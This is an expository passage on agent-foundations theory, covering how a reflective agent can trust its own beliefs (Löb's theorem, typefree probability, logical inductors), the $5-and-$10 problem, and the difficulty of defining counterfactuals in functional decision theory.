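But G is the claim that this probability is below 1, so the agent is certain of something false about itself. This causes no contradiction, because the agent can know its own probabilities to within any margin of error, however small, but never exactly. It is certain that its probability for G is above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on, but also that it is below 1, so it treats the probability as infinitely close to 1.

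*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows why the margin is necessary. Suppose we add the axiom "if the agent is certain of a sentence, it is certain that it is certain of that sentence". If the agent were certain of G, it would also be certain that it was certain of G, and so certain that G was false. It therefore can't be certain of G. But this argument proves G, and the agent is certain of whatever it can prove. So the axiom leads to a contradiction.

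Christiano and his co-authors proved that suitable probabilities exist but didn't give a way to compute them. No computer could calculate them to every desired accuracy, and the same is true of any coherent probabilities for all of arithmetic.

Logical inductors are computable and have a different kind of self-trust. Garrabrant and colleagues proved, roughly, that an inductor learns to defer to its own later prices. Suppose that on day n it estimates the value of S on the condition that the price of S on day 2ⁿ is above 90 cents. As n grows, this estimate can't stay clearly below 90 cents. If it stayed at 80 cents, for example, a trader could buy a ticket on S at that price, with a refund if the later price wasn't above 90 cents. Whenever there was no refund, the trader could sell the ticket at a profit of at least 10 cents.

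This is much closer to how people trust their future selves. The inductor can expect its conclusion on day 2ⁿ to be better informed without predicting what that conclusion will be. It avoids Löb's theorem because its trust is approximate and never becomes a proof that its later beliefs are true. But the self-trust theorem gives no guarantee for any particular day, and it concerns the same inductor after more computing. An agent building a successor with a different program would need a separate reason to trust it.

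*Formalizing the presumption of independence* discusses another possibility, an algorithm that revises its estimate of a quantity as it reads arguments about it. Suppose the algorithm reads an argument that there is a second argument showing the quantity to be large. If it trusts itself, it should raise its estimate before reading the second argument. The paper considers it plausible that an algorithm could work this way, because Löb's theorem and similar obstacles don't seem to apply.

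### When searching longer makes the choice worse

An agent that knows its own program faces another difficulty when choosing between two actions. It seems to need to know what would happen if it took each one, but its program determines which one it takes, so taking the other is logically impossible.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5, I get x dollars, and if I take the $10, I get y dollars". If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent searches for long enough, it takes the $5, even though the problem seems very easy.

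Let P be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". Suppose P is provable. The agent will find the proof and take the $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because "I take the $10" is false and a false statement implies anything. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's proof system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P. The agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

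The argument is logically correct. The agent doesn't take the $10, so the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true in the logician's sense. But this kind of "if" is a bad guide to action. A longer search causes the mistake here, because an agent that gave up before reaching the proof would take the $10.

Looking for short proofs first would help in this simple case, since there are very short proofs that each bill is worth its face value. But misleading proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world becomes harder to predict. In a complicated situation, the agent may find the misleading proof first.

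Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent can make the same mistake when it is only 95% sure of its situation, so the problem remains even if the chance of hardware failure keeps a real agent from ever being certain of its own actions. Uncertainty can also lead to bad comparisons. Suppose a robot almost always takes the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It might reason that if it went right it would be insane, with terrible consequences, and so go left even if the right path is better.

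Another approach is to make the agent try every action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. With enough similar choices, it can learn what each action leads to. But taking an action unpredictably can have different results from having a policy of taking it. A security guard who steals once, at random, might get away with it, while someone with a policy of stealing might never get the job, because a good interviewer would notice.

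An agent that knows it won't take an action can't use the usual formula for the probability of an outcome given that action. The formula divides by the probability of the action, which is 0, so it gives 0/0.

### Asking what would follow from a different output

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made this kind of question central to a general theory of choice in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They proposed that an agent should think of itself as choosing the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) gives the example of the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If both players follow functional decision theory (FDT) and know that they both do, they will make the same choice, so each should compare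 "we both cooperate" with "we both defect" and choose to cooperate.

But a deterministic program gives only one output for a given input, so at least one of the options being compared is as impossible as a different digit of pi. The title of MIRI's article expresses a defence of comparing them anyway, which is that an agent makes the bad outcomes inconsistent by choosing well. On this view, it is no surprise if the rejected option turns out to have been impossible. Still, the agent has to judge how good that option would have been before it can reject it.

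In *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (October 2026), Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata, argued that the required comparison has no definite meaning. FDT needs an account of what else would change if a program gave a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares admitted they didn't know how to construct one and called this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, but elsewhere they described the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Taylor thinks it is philosophical. In her view, there are no facts about what would follow if a program gave an output it doesn't give, so FDT is ill-defined and nobody can formalise it adequately.

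The question is hard because PA proves the output of any program that halts. If we assume a different output and keep all of PA, we get a contradiction, from which everything follows. To get a useful answer, we have to give up some part of arithmetic, but arithmetic doesn't determine which part. Suppose we decide that a step of the program that adds 2 and 2 would have given 5. Then almost every other sum would change too.

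Ordinary questions about cause and effect have less of this problem. We can flip a switch, leave the wiring alone, and see whether the light comes on, but we can't run an experiment in which the same program gives a different output for the same input.

Rival theories face some of the same problem. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents* describes causal decision theory as the view that you should do whatever would be most likely to bring about good outcomes if you did it. A program that knows its own code and follows this theory must also consider what would happen if it took an action that its code may rule out.

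Taylor has considered two ways to avoid relying on such impossible situations. One is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened. While an agent is still deciding, it doesn't know which action it will take, so it can treat several as possible and compare what it can prove about each. But this brings back the mistake with the $5 bill if the agent becomes sure of its action too early.

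The other is to say that if the agent had acted differently, its code would have been different. This describes a possible world without contradiction. A critic replied that such a world might differ from ours in many other ways. Suppose a robot has learned from long experience that going left pays $10 and going right pays less. A world in which its code made it go right anyway might be an odd one where going right pays $100, but that gives the actual robot no reason to go right.

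*Contaminated Worlds Theory* offers a more hopeful view of FDT. It suggests that FDT might be limited enough in scope to be captured by a consistent formal system, if the agent's models of mathematics were kept strictly separate from mathematics itself. The paper describes this idea as speculative, and nobody has yet produced such a system.

*How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026) uses a parable to illustrate how planners work in practice. A robot on a space station launches pizzas to its customers. To plan a delivery, it simulates only the pizza's flight at different launch speeds and directions. One route takes 15 minutes and another takes an hour, so they are easy to compare. The robot could also simulate the entire station, including itself, but this more realistic simulation could never show it choosing a route that its program rules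 out. When a robot tries to plan with the full simulation, the simulated robot starts a simulation of its own, and so on until the computer runs out of memory.

More memory would only add more simulations inside simulations. The useful model works because it leaves out the robot's program and treats the launch as a variable. This is enough for delivering pizza, where the planets don't depend on how the robot makes decisions. But in the prisoner's dilemma, the other player runs the same program, so a model that leaves it out can't predict what that player will do.
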